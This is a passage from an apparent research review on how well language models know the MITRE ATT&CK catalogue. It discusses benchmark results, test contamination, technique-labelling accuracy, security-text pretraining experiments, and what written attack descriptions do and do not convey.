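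CTIBench is more systematic. Its largest part has 2,500 multiple-choice questions, including 1,578 from MITRE and 750 from the CWE list of weaknesses. (The sources Alam and colleagues list add up to only 2,400.) GPT-4o wrote most of the questions from web pages, and people checked them against the pages, removing those that had several right answers or couldn't be answered from the page. As *CTIConnect* (2025) points out, the models had no documents to search when they answered.

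The table gives three of CTIBench's results. For the last column, Alam and colleagues took 50 published reports on attacks, replaced the names of the attackers and their campaigns with placeholders, and asked each model who was responsible.

| Model | Multiple choice | Labelling malware with techniques (F1) | Attacker correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 0.64 | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.7% | 0.47 | 52% |
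| Gemini 1.5 | 65.4% | 0.46 | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3% | 0.16 | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.1% | 0.31 | 44% |

With four options per question, blind guessing scores 25%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, GPT-4's score of 71.0% means that it knew about 61% of the answers, and GPT-3.5's 54.1% means that it knew about 39%. These estimates probably overstate what the models could have produced unaided, because they only had to recognise the right answer among the options.

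The two weakest models show that a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of how well a model can use its knowledge. Llama 3 8B beat GPT-3.5 by seven points on the questions but scored only half as high as GPT-3.5 at labelling malware.

The last column is some of the better evidence that models retain incident write-ups as well as catalogues. To name the attacker in a report without names, a model must have retained either information about that attacker's past behaviour or the report itself. The test can't distinguish between these, but both would come from published accounts of attacks.

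Alam and colleagues also found that the larger models tended to get the same multiple-choice questions wrong. The models may have learned the same mistakes from the same web pages. Or some of the official answers may be wrong, in which case the best-informed models would all lose marks on the same questions.

MITRE's own test, the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL), asks multiple-choice questions about offensive operations. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was the first to answer more than 90% correctly. (The paper also includes separate tests of models as agents on a simulated network.) By February 2025, when the paper was published, even a model that anyone could download had this kind of written knowledge, so the test probably does little to distinguish the best current models.

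### When the questions come from the catalogue

A test is contaminated if the model's training corpus included its questions or the texts they came from. At least 93% of CTIBench's multiple-choice questions come from catalogues that MITRE runs, so by this definition almost all of them are contaminated for any model trained on the open web.

Testing whether a model retained MITRE's pages requires questions about those pages, but a security manager wants to know whether the model can help with an attack nobody has described yet, and such questions are a poor guide to that. If the model hadn't seen the CTIBench questions themselves, a high score is reasonable evidence that it retained the pages, but only weak evidence of skill.

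That condition gets harder to meet each year. Alam and colleagues published their questions and answers in 2024, and later models may have been trained on them. Such a model could score well by memorizing those answers, without having retained anything else from ATT&CK. Better knowledge of security may therefore not explain all of the improvement between a 2024 score and a 2026 score.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) took more precautions than most researchers against contamination, where a model has already seen test material in training. The risk was serious because their test, which has 25 simulated incidents with 229 questions, was taken from free training sites whose solutions are public. They had a language model reword each scenario, replaced the names of companies and people with general terms, and gave evidence files neutral names. They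 removed questions that relied on memorised facts, such as the name of a ransomware family. They also tested the models on tasks published after the models' training cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better than earlier models, especially on the more complex tasks, and the researchers say the results on the newly published tasks supported their findings.

These changes make the results better evidence of skill but worse evidence about retention, because a test without recall questions can't show that a model recalled anything.

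Test designers can also keep replacing the questions. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes a successor to CTIBench that removes duplicates and continually draws new tasks from the current versions of ATT&CK and the US vulnerability database. This helps with memorised questions, but most of ATT&CK stays the same between releases, so a new question may still test old facts. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) instead takes its material from the daily work of threat analysts and has security researchers write the reference answers. That should reduce the overlap with public catalogues, but it makes the test much more expensive to extend.

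### Labelling real reports

Analysts often need to read an account of an attack and list the ATT&CK techniques in it. This is harder for a model than multiple choice, because it has to notice each relevant action, match it to one of several hundred entries, and leave out everything that doesn't fit.

One example in CTIBench describes Janicab, malware for Macs. The description mentions recording audio and taking screenshots, which match the technique names Audio Capture (T1123) and Screen Capture (T1113) almost word for word. It also mentions that the attackers signed the program with a valid Apple developer identity. The right label for that is Subvert Trust Controls (T1553), which a model is unlikely to choose unless it knows how MITRE groups such behaviour.

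CTIBench's descriptions come from MITRE's own pages, which also list the answers. Reports by security companies are longer and messier, and models do worse on them. Kumarasinghe, Lekssays and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Ranking for Automated Adversarial Technique Annotation in Security Text*, concluded that general language models were "not yet capable of fully addressing this challenge". They got better results from a sequence of smaller models that ranked MITRE's entries by how well each matched a passage. They removed any ATT&CK identifiers from the reports beforehand so that a model couldn't copy the answers.

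In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two open models still had low F1 scores, between 0.13 and 0.22 when the researchers pooled all the labels and between 0.08 and 0.14 when they gave every technique equal weight. Equal weighting stops common techniques from dominating the score, so the models evidently did worse on rare ones. One likely reason is that rare techniques appear in less text. Kumarasinghe and colleagues found that MITRE cited no report for 109 of the 594 techniques and sub-techniques in an earlier edition of ATT&CK.

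*MEvince* (2026) presents a method built for this task, which checks each proposed technique against evidence in a malware report. The method reached an F1 of 0.310 for exact identifiers, compared with 0.264 for the best alternative, which was based on Llama 3.1 70B. When a sub-technique was counted as correct if its parent was right, the scores rose to 0.386 and 0.379, so much of the method's advantage came from telling closely related sub-techniques apart.

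These low scores don't all reflect ignorance of ATT&CK, because analysts also disagree about labels and a model can lose marks for a defensible choice. Human experts struggled with the questions in *AttackSeqBench* too. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) used software based on a language model to extract the sequence of events from 408 reports, then had GPT-4o write questions about it. They discarded about 36% of the questions, which left 1,697 about tactics, 1,917 about techniques and 2,635 yes-or-no questions about procedures. Three security experts who tried a sample averaged 63%. They got only 51% right on tactics, with four options to choose from, and 64% right on procedures, where guessing would get 50%.

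Some of the experts' errors may be errors in the answer key, since no human analyst established the sequence of events in each report. Ma and colleagues also compared seven ordinary language models with five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models had no substantial advantage and did markedly worse in most cases. This could be because the questions depend more on knowing how MITRE classifies things than on reasoning, though flawed questions could also explain it.

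Models have even more trouble when they have no written report to work from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) tested five models on threat hunting, or searching a system's records for signs of an intruder. The best model reached the passing mark on 5 of 13 ATT&CK tactics, and the other four reached it on none. Current models score well on question-and-answer tests, but a threat hunter has to find the traces of an attack among a great deal of ordinary activity and then recognise the technique from them.

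Most of the models in the labelling studies date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small or free to download. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better, but the gap between recognising an answer and finding one has appeared in models of very different sizes.

### Invented and confused identifiers

Few published tests measure free recall, in which a model states facts about ATT&CK without answer options or a report to work from. Those that do show models giving convincing but false answers. *CyberLLM-FINDS 2025* (2026) reports how a model fine-tuned on ATT&CK material answered questions about T1110, the ID for Brute Force, the technique of trying many passwords. The model called it "Process Enumeration and Mimikatz use in a targeted attack", a name that doesn't exist in ATT&CK. Asked whether T1110 was a brute-force attack, it said no. In another passage, it named T1110 "Execution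 of arbitrary commands" and called it a tactic rather than a technique.

These answers have the form of an ATT&CK entry, with a number, a title and a description in roughly MITRE's style. The model had learned what the entries look like but not which name goes with which number. A tester who checked only whether the answers sounded right would have greatly overestimated what the model knew.

Stronger models rarely invent technique identifiers. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), 94.91% of the identifiers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced from reports existed in version 15.1 of ATT&CK, and some of the rest may have been genuine identifiers from another version.

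The test behind this figure is lenient. An identifier counts as valid if it exists anywhere in the catalogue, even if it belongs to a different technique, and the model may have copied some identifiers from the reports. The figure shows that a good recent model mostly produces identifiers that exist, but not how often it would match one to the right name from memory.

A model can also remember every name and identifier and still choose the wrong technique. Gwak and colleagues give the example of Ingress Tool Transfer, in which an attacker brings tools into a network, and Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, in which an attacker sends data out. A model could confuse the two because both can involve the same network programs. In another of their examples, malware changes a Windows setting to make itself start automatically. If a summary leaves out which setting changed, the model could choose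 the general technique Modify Registry instead of the more specific one for automatic starting.

### Does it help to supply ATT&CK's text?

If a model had retained everything useful in ATT&CK, giving it ATT&CK's text should make no difference. Gwak and colleagues tested this with four models. They gave each model commands from simulated attacks and asked it to list the ten most likely ATT&CK techniques in order. In one condition the models had only what they had learned in training, and in another they also had MITRE's descriptions of the 203 main techniques.

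The table shows how often the right technique was among the ten, and the mean reciprocal rank, which is higher the closer the right technique was to the top. Each answer scores 1 if the right technique is first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if it is missing. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all the commands.

| Model | In the top ten, without text | In the top ten, with text | Mean reciprocal rank, without text | Mean reciprocal rank, with text |
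|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0% | 96.1% | 0.782 | 0.803 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.6% | 92.6% | 0.700 | 0.718 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.0% | 77.7% | 0.502 | 0.657 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 79.5% | 0.440 | 0.558 |

The text helped Mistral's and Meta's models a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120B, a free model from OpenAI, gained only about as much as results vary between runs (a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.04). These two models seem to have already had most of the information they needed for the main techniques.

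The models may have seen some of these exact questions, with their answers, during training. Some of the commands came from Caldera, MITRE's free tool for simulating attacks, and its public files list the ATT&CK identifier alongside each command. Such exposure could have raised the scores of all four models, and might have raised them most for the models that memorize best.

With the 453 sub-techniques added, the full text was too long for the models' inputs, so the researchers had gpt-oss-120B summarise it. With the summaries, gpt-oss-120B's mean reciprocal rank rose to 0.751, but Llama's fell back to 0.438, no better than with no text. The researchers suspect that the summaries suited the model that wrote them and left out details that the other models needed.

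Other 2026 studies also found that reference text helps. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) tested models on identifying techniques from low-level records of computer activity. Even a reasoning version of Foundation-Sec-8B, a Cisco model with extra training on security text, did better with ATT&CK's list of techniques in the prompt. The right technique was among its first five answers 56.3% of the time, up from 49.2% without the list. For the open models that labelled real reports, external knowledge added 0.10 to F1, more than any change of settings did.

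Reference text can also lead a model to report techniques that aren't there. In *MEvince*'s comparison, retrieval from ATT&CK did better than asking the model alone, and it found more of the right techniques than any other method, with a recall of 0.424. But its precision was only 0.191, so roughly four in five of its labels were wrong. Ma and colleagues also found retrieval disappointing on their questions about attack sequences.

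An improvement doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge. It may have retained a technique but not retrieved it until it appeared in the text, much as a person may recognise a word they couldn't recall. To separate these cases, one could first ask each model to describe the techniques from memory, then supply text only for those it described correctly. If the text still helped, the model must have had knowledge that it wasn't using.

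## Does training on security text produce this knowledge, and how far does it carry?

Several teams have tested this by training a finished model further on security text and asking it the same questions before and after, mostly with models of about 8 billion parameters. The extra training usually raised scores on questions close to the added text, such as which ATT&CK techniques a piece of malware uses. It raised scores much less on broader security exams. None of these teams checked whether the training helped a model carry out an attack. They also didn't compare models pretrained with and without ATT&CK, so their results don't show how much ATT&CK itself contributed.

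### What the extra text adds

Yu and colleagues tested their PRIMUS corpora on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one copy on Primus-Seed, the hand-picked corpus that includes ATT&CK, another on 2.57 billion tokens of security text from FineWeb, and a third on both, going through the text twice in each case. They then gave the original and the three copies the same seven tests, with five solved questions as examples and no written reasoning.

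| Test | Original | Primus-Seed | FineWeb text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling malware with ATT&CK techniques (F1) | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.301 | 0.314 |
| CTIBench multiple choice | 64.2% | 66.1% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| Matching a vulnerability to its CWE weakness | 59.1% | 61.0% | 66.8% | 67.8% |
| CISSP, a professional certificate | 70.7% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| CyberMetric, general security questions | 85.6% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 86.6% |
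| SecEval, general security questions | 49.7% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| Average error in predicting a vulnerability's severity (lower is better) | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.09 |

Yu and colleagues sum this up as a gain of 15.88%. They added the six scores and subtracted the severity error, which gives 2.29 for the original model and 2.66 for the copy trained on both corpora. Almost half of the increase comes from the severity predictions, which have little to do with attack techniques, and about a quarter comes from matching vulnerabilities to weaknesses. Without the severity error, the gain would have been 5.2%, or about three points per test.

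Technique labelling improved, but Primus-Seed, which contains MITRE's own text, helped less than the FineWeb text did. The comparison is unfair because the FineWeb portion is more than thirteen times as long. The labelling test also has only 60 descriptions, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

The labelling score also depends partly on how a model answers, not just on its knowledge. After training the model on both corpora, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 835 examples of everyday security tasks and general conversation. These examples are unlikely to have taught it much about ATT&CK, yet its labelling score rose again, from 0.314 to 0.335.

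Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B shows more clearly which questions benefit from this training. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5.1 billion tokens of security text (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, 2025). They built the corpus from scratch partly because common quality filters removed some ATT&CK and CVE pages. They also repeated good text about tactics, techniques and procedures so that it made up more of the training data.

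Over ten runs, the model's average score on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions rose from 62.3% to 66.2%. On matching vulnerabilities to weaknesses, it rose from 63.0% to 72.0%. But its CyberMetric score stayed at 84.8%, and its SecBench score fell from 73.5% to 72.3%, a drop close to the normal variation between runs. The two tests with gains depend heavily on public catalogues such as ATT&CK and CWE. CyberMetric draws on standards, books and research papers, and human experts wrote many of SecBench's questions as entries in a contest. The extra training evidently helped with catalogue questions but not with the other two tests.

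Kassianik and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, a general model nearly nine times the size of Foundation-Sec-8B. Llama scored about the same as Foundation-Sec-8B on the two catalogue tests (67.8% and 70.9%) but did better on the other two (91.8% and 83.2%). Training on security text made up for Foundation-Sec-8B's smaller size only on the tests whose questions were close to that text.

The Cisco team also says that Foundation-Sec-8B, after fine-tuning for the task, beat Llama 3.1 8B by more than 10% at extracting ATT&CK techniques from threat reports. This is the claim most relevant to ATT&CK, but it is weak evidence because it comes from an internal evaluation without published questions or scores.

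### Frameworks gained more than attack skills

Suryanto and colleagues made a similar three-way comparison for RedSage, starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, a version of Qwen3 that Alibaba had not fine-tuned for conversation. They wrote their own test of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, which separates questions about frameworks from questions about hacking skills and tools.

| Type of question | Original | Web text | Hand-picked text | Both |
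|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks such as ATT&CK and CWE | 81.9% | 83.3% | 84.6% | 84.9% |
| General security knowledge | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.1% |
| Offensive skills | 88.2% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.7% |
| Command-line tools | 85.1% | 85.3% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Hacking tools in Kali Linux | 78.9% | 79.3% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Scores rose by three points on the framework questions but only half a point on the offensive-skills questions, even though the hand-picked text included 37.8 million tokens on offensive skills, mostly tutorials and solutions to practice exercises, and 10.5 million on frameworks. The original model already did well on offensive skills, so it had less room to improve there. But training on both kinds of text also removed a smaller share of its errors on offensive skills, 4% compared with about 17% on frameworks.

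One plausible reason is that framework questions depend on names and categories that few other texts contain, while general computing text covers much of the material in the offensive questions. Alibaba had trained the original model on 36 trillion tokens, so the model probably already had most of that general knowledge. A language model wrote the questions from the same hand-picked documents that RedSage trained on, so the framework score is a good measure of whether RedSage retained those documents, but it gives little idea of how well RedSage would handle unfamiliar material.

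On nine tests by other researchers, the average rose from 80.8% to 84.6%. About four-fifths of that gain came from two tests about software vulnerabilities. On SECURE's ATT&CK questions, which concern industrial control systems, the score rose only from 93.8% to 94.0%. The original model had evidently learned most of this material in its ordinary pretraining, so it had little left to gain.

### The largest gain, and how to read it

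MiST shows by far the biggest improvement in technique labelling. Ovadia and colleagues compared their finished 8-billion-parameter model with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on AthenaBench, a newer relative of CTIBench. The score for extracting ATT&CK techniques rose from 9.4% to 57.3%, slightly above the 53.2% that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored with reasoning switched off. A 32-billion-parameter MiST model improved from 26.0% to 55.2%. The smaller model also got better at naming the attacker responsible for a reported attack, from 15.0% to 24.6%, so it may have retained more from accounts of real attacks.

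Not all of this should be credited to stored facts about ATT&CK. Some of MiST's rewritten training documents explain why a particular ATT&CK technique or severity score applies to the text, which is close to the task being tested. So the model may have gained as much from practice at labelling as from knowledge of the labels.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the security text with the effect of fine-tuning. Ovadia and colleagues built MiST-8B from Qwen3-8B-Base and did their own fine-tuning. They compared it with Alibaba's chat model, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on different data. Some of the gap could therefore come from how the two models respond to questions.

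MiST's measured gain depends a lot on which model it is compared with. Suryanto and colleagues tested the base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with five solved examples, and it scored 93.8% on SECURE's ATT&CK questions. Ovadia and colleagues report 83.8% for the chat model and 94.3% for MiST, so almost all of that ten-point gain could come from answering in the expected form. On CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, the chat model scored 58.2%, the base model with examples 68.8%, and MiST 79.3%, so about half of the gain remains when MiST is compared with the base model. These are rough estimates because the two teams ran their tests differently.

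### Rewording, repetition and later practice

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether rewriting the documents helped. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 2.4 billion tokens of unaltered security text from their own sources and PRIMUS, roughly twice as much text as MiST's rewritten corpus, and then fine-tuned it the same way as MiST. The resulting model improved on the original Qwen3-8B, but MiST beat it on nearly every test. This comparison is cleaner than the one with Alibaba's chat model because both models had the same starting point and fine-tuning.

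Exact repetition seems to be less useful. Yu and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on 230 million tokens of security text from FineWeb with near-duplicates removed, and another on the same number of tokens sampled with the duplicates left in. The copy trained without near-duplicates did clearly better on multiple-choice security questions. If the same holds in ordinary pretraining, models would learn a technique better when many companies have described it in their own words than when it appears only on copies of MITRE's page.

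Learning from text can also make later training more effective. Ovadia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train MiST and Qwen3-8B on three tasks with checkable answers: matching a vulnerability record to its weakness, predicting its severity, and naming the weakness in a piece of faulty code. MiST outperformed Qwen3-8B at every checkpoint. It also gained more from fine-tuning on PrimeVul, a test made up of pairs of functions from real software, one vulnerable and one repaired.

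But before that special training, MiST did poorly on PrimeVul. The final 8-billion-parameter model judged both functions in a pair correctly only 10% of the time when it answered directly, and 15% when it reasoned first. Tossing a coin for each function would get both right 25% of the time. Models fall below this when they tend to give the same verdict on two nearly identical functions. Although MiST had trained on a lot of text about software weaknesses, it usually couldn't tell faulty code from the corrected version.

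### A smaller model with no clear gain

Mahara trained one copy of SmolLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the Alpha-Root corpus and another on the FineWeb portion of PRIMUS for comparison. To save memory, Mahara updated only about 17% of the parameters, including some added for this training, and stored the rest at low precision. Mahara then tested the models on the computer-security section of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

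Mahara ran each model ten times, with between zero and five solved examples and at two levels of numerical precision. Individual scores ranged from 25%, which is what guessing would score, to 38%. The original model averaged 31.0% over the ten runs, the copy trained on PRIMUS 30.6%, and the copy that completed training on Alpha-Root with the same settings 29.6%.

This is weak evidence that the text was useless. The test has only 100 questions, so at these scores chance can move a result by about nine points in either direction. Kassianik and colleagues decided not to use the test for that reason. The model's near-chance score may also reflect trouble with multiple-choice questions in general. Still, the PRIMUS text that raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores produced no measurable gain here, so the benefit depends on the model and the training method as well as the text.

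### Teaching a model the catalogue's numbers

The most direct experiment on ATT&CK itself comes from Grambling State University in Louisiana. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (August 2026, revised in October) describes a 0.9-billion-parameter model that the author pretrained on about 5.2 billion tokens using two desktop machines, then fine-tuned for conversation.

A first attempt to teach the model about attacks largely failed. The training data included 338 short conversations made from 77 CISA advisories, but these were only about 0.03% of the mixture, alongside about 1.07 million general conversations. On five questions about technique identifiers, the model's average score rose from 0 to 0.4 out of 10.

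For the October version, the author added a second round of fine-tuning with a dictionary of 622 ATT&CK identifiers. Each identifier had nine rows, for a total of 5,598. Three rows trained the model to give the name for a number, three to give the number for a name, and three to give the tactic. The author left out 50 other identifiers for testing, along with 34 related to an earlier test, and mixed in general conversations to limit forgetting.

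The table compares the model before this round of training with three versions trained in different ways. The middle column is the share of important facts the model recalled from advisories it had trained on. The last column is its score on 40 general questions, graded by another language model.

| Second round of training | Taught identifiers named correctly | Facts recalled from taught advisories | General questions (0–10) |
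|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 5.42 |
| Advisories only | 0% | 27.0% | 5.00 |
| Advisories and dictionary, three passes | 82.0% | 15.3% | 4.53 |
| Advisories and dictionary, five passes | 97.0% | 35.1% | 5.15 |

The author asked for the names in wording that hadn't appeared in training, so the model had learned the pairings and not just the original questions. Another version reached 99.5% but had the lowest score on general questions, 4.31. Three passes through the dictionary took about 15 minutes. Most of the remaining errors were near misses, such as another sub-technique under the same parent or an identifier one digit off.

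The model named none of the 50 omitted identifiers correctly in any run, though the names it gave were those of real techniques. For T1001.001, which is Junk Data, it answered Protocol or Service Impersonation, another sub-technique of Data Obfuscation. The version the author chose for further work gave the correct parent identifier for all 36 omitted sub-techniques, but this required no knowledge of the techniques because the parent's number is the first part of the number in the question.

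The model also produced almost none of the expected facts about attackers and malware outside its training text. The author asked it 118 questions about such groups, software, campaigns and vulnerabilities, and its answers contained between 1.8% and 3.1% of the expected facts, mostly general ones such as the word "Windows". When asked about BRONZE BUTLER, a group that ATT&CK links to China, it called the group "Browser Group of Service" and gave a vague list of industries as its targets.

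In a further test, each question about an omitted identifier came with the correct ATT&CK entry. The model could have copied the name from the entry, but it used the entry correctly at most twice in 50 questions. Around four-fifths of its answers followed the pattern of the CISA conversations and consisted largely of common technique numbers. Fine-tuning had taught it this form of answer so strongly that it usually failed to use the supplied entry. A fine-tuned model can therefore have learned hundreds of ATT&CK entries and still be poor at looking one up.

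The differences between versions of the training are less certain than the 0% score on identifiers omitted from training. Two versions trained on the same rows for the same number of passes, differing only in the order of the rows, recalled 35.1% and 22.1% of the facts from the advisories. Most versions were run only two or three times, so the apparent drop from 27.0% to 15.3% when the dictionary was added could be partly or wholly due to chance. The rise from 0% to 82% or more on taught identifiers is far too large to be due to chance.

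In an earlier paper, *CyberLLM-FINDS 2025*, the same author and two colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, on 2,398 prompts and responses about ATT&CK. The paper leaves comparing the model with other standard models to future work, so it doesn't show how much the training added.

### Why a model can't work out a missing number

ATT&CK's technique numbers are arbitrary, so a model that knows T1112 is Modify Registry and T1114 is Email Collection can't work out from those two that T1113 is Screen Capture.

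A bigger model wouldn't solve this. Matching 622 known names to 622 numbers takes less than a kilobyte of information, so even a model with 0.9 billion parameters has plenty of room for 50 more. The model lacked the information itself, and a frontier model (one of the most capable available) would also fail on these numbers if its training data never paired them with their names.

Descriptions of techniques are different, because a model that knows what phishing is and how people use telephones could make a good guess at what Spearphishing Voice means, even without any text from ATT&CK. It might also recognise a new attack from its similarity to older ones. The Grambling State experiment used the part of the catalogue where this kind of reasoning helps least, so its result of zero is very little evidence of whether models can generalise from descriptions of attacks.

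The near-zero scores on unfamiliar groups and software are also weak evidence about frontier models. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on nearly 7,000 times as many tokens as Grambling State used for its model. Training data on that scale probably includes many reports about well-known groups, whether or not it includes MITRE's own pages. Larger models also tend to retain a fact after fewer repetitions.

Fine-tuning on short questions and answers is also not a good substitute for pretraining. A web corpus can describe the same technique in a news story, a manual and a technical report, which gives a model several ways to connect it to other things. The dictionary only repeated a few patterns. Yu and colleagues chose further pretraining for their corpora partly because earlier research had found that fine-tuning on new facts can make models more likely to invent things. The collapse into lists of technique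 numbers may be an extreme case of this in a very small model.

### What these experiments leave mixed together

In the main comparisons for PRIMUS, Foundation-Sec-8B, RedSage and MiST, the researchers added many kinds of security text at once. In PRIMUS, MITRE's material was less than 0.1% of the combined corpus. If the Llama model trained on that corpus got better at labelling techniques, the reason could be ATT&CK's own text, the thousands of company web pages that describe similar attacks, or both. The comparisons also lack a model trained for just as long on non-security text, which would show how much of the gain came from extra training in general.

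These experiments probably measure the benefit of additional exposure, as the high starting score on SECURE's ATT&CK questions suggests. That benefit could be much smaller than the benefit of the first exposure, so a small gain from Primus-Seed doesn't mean that ATT&CK contributed little to what Llama already knew.

None of these studies pretrained two models that differed only in whether their training data included ATT&CK. The Grambling State study comes closest, because it compared training on the advisories alone with training on the advisories and the dictionary. But it only fine-tuned a small model, and the two training sets also differed in how much general conversation they included. Its author also hadn't checked whether the pretraining data contained the omitted identifiers. The comparison shows that the model learned the dictionary's contents when trained on it, but it can't show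 what ATT&CK adds to the pretraining of a large model.

Almost all of these scores are for short answers to questions. Suryanto and colleagues also had a language model grade longer written answers, and RedSage's were correct about seven percentage points more often than Qwen3-8B's. Across the models they tested, answers about tools were generally worse than answers about general knowledge. Even on the tool questions, a model only had to describe what to do, without using a tool or dealing with an error.

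Ovadia and colleagues say they didn't thoroughly test MiST on using tools or on long tasks, and that their results show better knowledge and analysis, not readiness for live security work. Kassianik and colleagues left out a set of tests that included autonomous attacks because they wanted to measure knowledge. Without a trial on a practice network, nobody can tell whether MiST, which gained 48 points at labelling techniques, also got better at using them.

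## What can a written account of an attack teach, and what does it leave out?

A reader can learn from an ATT&CK entry what a technique is called, what attackers use it for, who has used it and how defenders detect it. The entry contains little about any particular target, the tools an attacker would need, or what to do when a step fails. Other public texts fill some of these gaps. Research on how language models learn suggests they will retain widely discussed techniques well and obscure ones poorly, and will pick up facts and working methods from different kinds of documents. Researchers have tested only some of these predictions on security text.

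### One entry, field by field

MITRE's entry for Phishing (T1566), last changed in May 2026, opens with a description of about 200 words. It defines phishing as electronically delivered social engineering (deceiving people rather than breaking into machines) and distinguishes spearphishing from mass mailings. It then lists the common variations, including malicious attachments and links, messages on social media, forged sender addresses and replies inserted into an existing email conversation. A reader learns the vocabulary and gets a good idea of the range. But the description gives each variation only a phrase or a sentence, and it doesn't explain what makes a message believable, which is probably the hardest part of phishing.

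The tactic field, Initial Access, gives the purpose of phishing and places it near the start of an attack. The entry also lists six platforms, such as Windows, Linux and office software, but says nothing more specific about the target. In the 2020 design that Strom and colleagues describe, an entry could also have a field for the conditions a technique depends on, such as a particular software version. The Phishing entry has no such field, and even if it did, the field would cover systems in general, not the mail filter at one company.

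Eleven examples of use follow, eight by named groups and three involving named malware. Most record only that someone used phishing to get in or to deliver malware. Three add a detail, such as the sender address that the group MuddyWater used to imitate Microsoft's support team.

MITRE's filing rules partly explain why the examples give so little detail. If a report is specific enough, MITRE lists the example under a sub-technique such as Spearphishing Attachment. It uses the parent technique, Phishing, only when the report is too vague for that, and Strom and colleagues advise against listing the same example under both. The main Phishing page therefore tends to contain the least informative examples.

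The entry lists six mitigations, including antivirus software, staff training and checks that an email came from the domain it claims. These are general because MITRE avoids recommending particular products. MITRE's October 2026 release has only 44 mitigations for all 706 Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques, so many entries repeat much the same advice. An attacker could use the list to guess which defences to expect, but it doesn't show which ones a given company has or how well it has set them up.

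Detection advice is more specific to each technique, with 703 detection strategies in the same release. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Phishing across platforms* (2025) has six parts, one for each platform. Several describe a chain of events to look for: a message arrives, the user opens an attachment or link, a new program starts, and the computer contacts an outside address. Any one of these could be innocent, so defenders look for them together. As a result, a reader probably learns more about the usual order of events from this field than from the description. The field also lists the kinds of records where each event leaves a trace.

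In April 2025, this field included four sample searches that defenders could adapt to their own records to catch attackers. Each search gave suspicious events a risk score, and these searches were the closest thing to code in the entry. MITRE rebuilt the detection material in version 18 of ATT&CK, in October 2025. In MITRE's *Inside Cybersecurity*, Lex Crumpton, who leads the project's defensive work, calls the change "nothing short of a complete restructuring". The description of phishing stayed the same, word for word. A model trained on several years of web crawls could therefore have seen one description many times, along with two very different sets of detection advice.

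ATT&CK records what attackers did, so its entries have no field for a failed attempt, such as an email that a filter blocked, or for what the sender tried next.

### Five kinds of text compared

An incident write-up gives the steps of an attack in order. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram of one phishing attack, based on a public report, whose eight numbered steps start with an email attachment and end with the attacker's server controlling the victim's computer. ATT&CK's Phishing entry covers only the beginning of that sequence, and the rest falls under other techniques.

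The table compares write-ups with four other kinds of public text.

| Type of text | What it specifies | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, such as ATT&CK | The purpose of an action and the general ways of doing it | Tools, a particular target, and the order of steps in any one attack |
| Incident write-up | What one attacker did to one victim, mostly in order, with the traces left behind | The tools themselves, the attacker's reasons, and attempts that left no trace |
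| Exercise walkthrough | Each step that worked on one practice system, often with the author's reasoning | Defenders who react, and any doubt that the system has a way in |
| Public test repository | A small test of one technique that a computer can run | How to get in, how to avoid notice, and what to do next |
| Exploit code | One action against one flaw, in enough detail for a computer to carry it out | When the action would be useful, and everything before and after it |

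These texts differ both in how precise they are and in how much of an attack they cover. Exploit code is the most exact but covers a single action, while a write-up may cover a whole attack but describe each step in a sentence. Walkthroughs come closest to combining detail with sequence, partly because the practice system doesn't change. The writer also knows that the system was built to be solvable, which an attacker facing a real network can't assume.

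A corpus can contain all five, and a model could in principle take the sequence from one text and the detail from another. Ovadia and colleagues had a similar aim for defensive work. They included ATT&CK, Atomic Red Team's tests and several collections of detection rules in MiST's training data to connect abstract knowledge with security staff's daily work. They didn't report what each kind of text contributed.

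Nearly all of these texts cover failed steps poorly. Investigators reconstruct an attack from the traces it left, and walkthrough writers tend to leave out their failed attempts. Descriptions of failures are much more common in places that have little to do with attacks, such as forums where administrators and programmers ask for help with error messages.

### Common facts and rare ones

Models learn a fact more reliably if more documents mention it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention the people, places or things in both a question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. The pattern held for several sets of questions, several corpora and models of up to 176 billion parameters, and the paper also found evidence that the relationship was causal.

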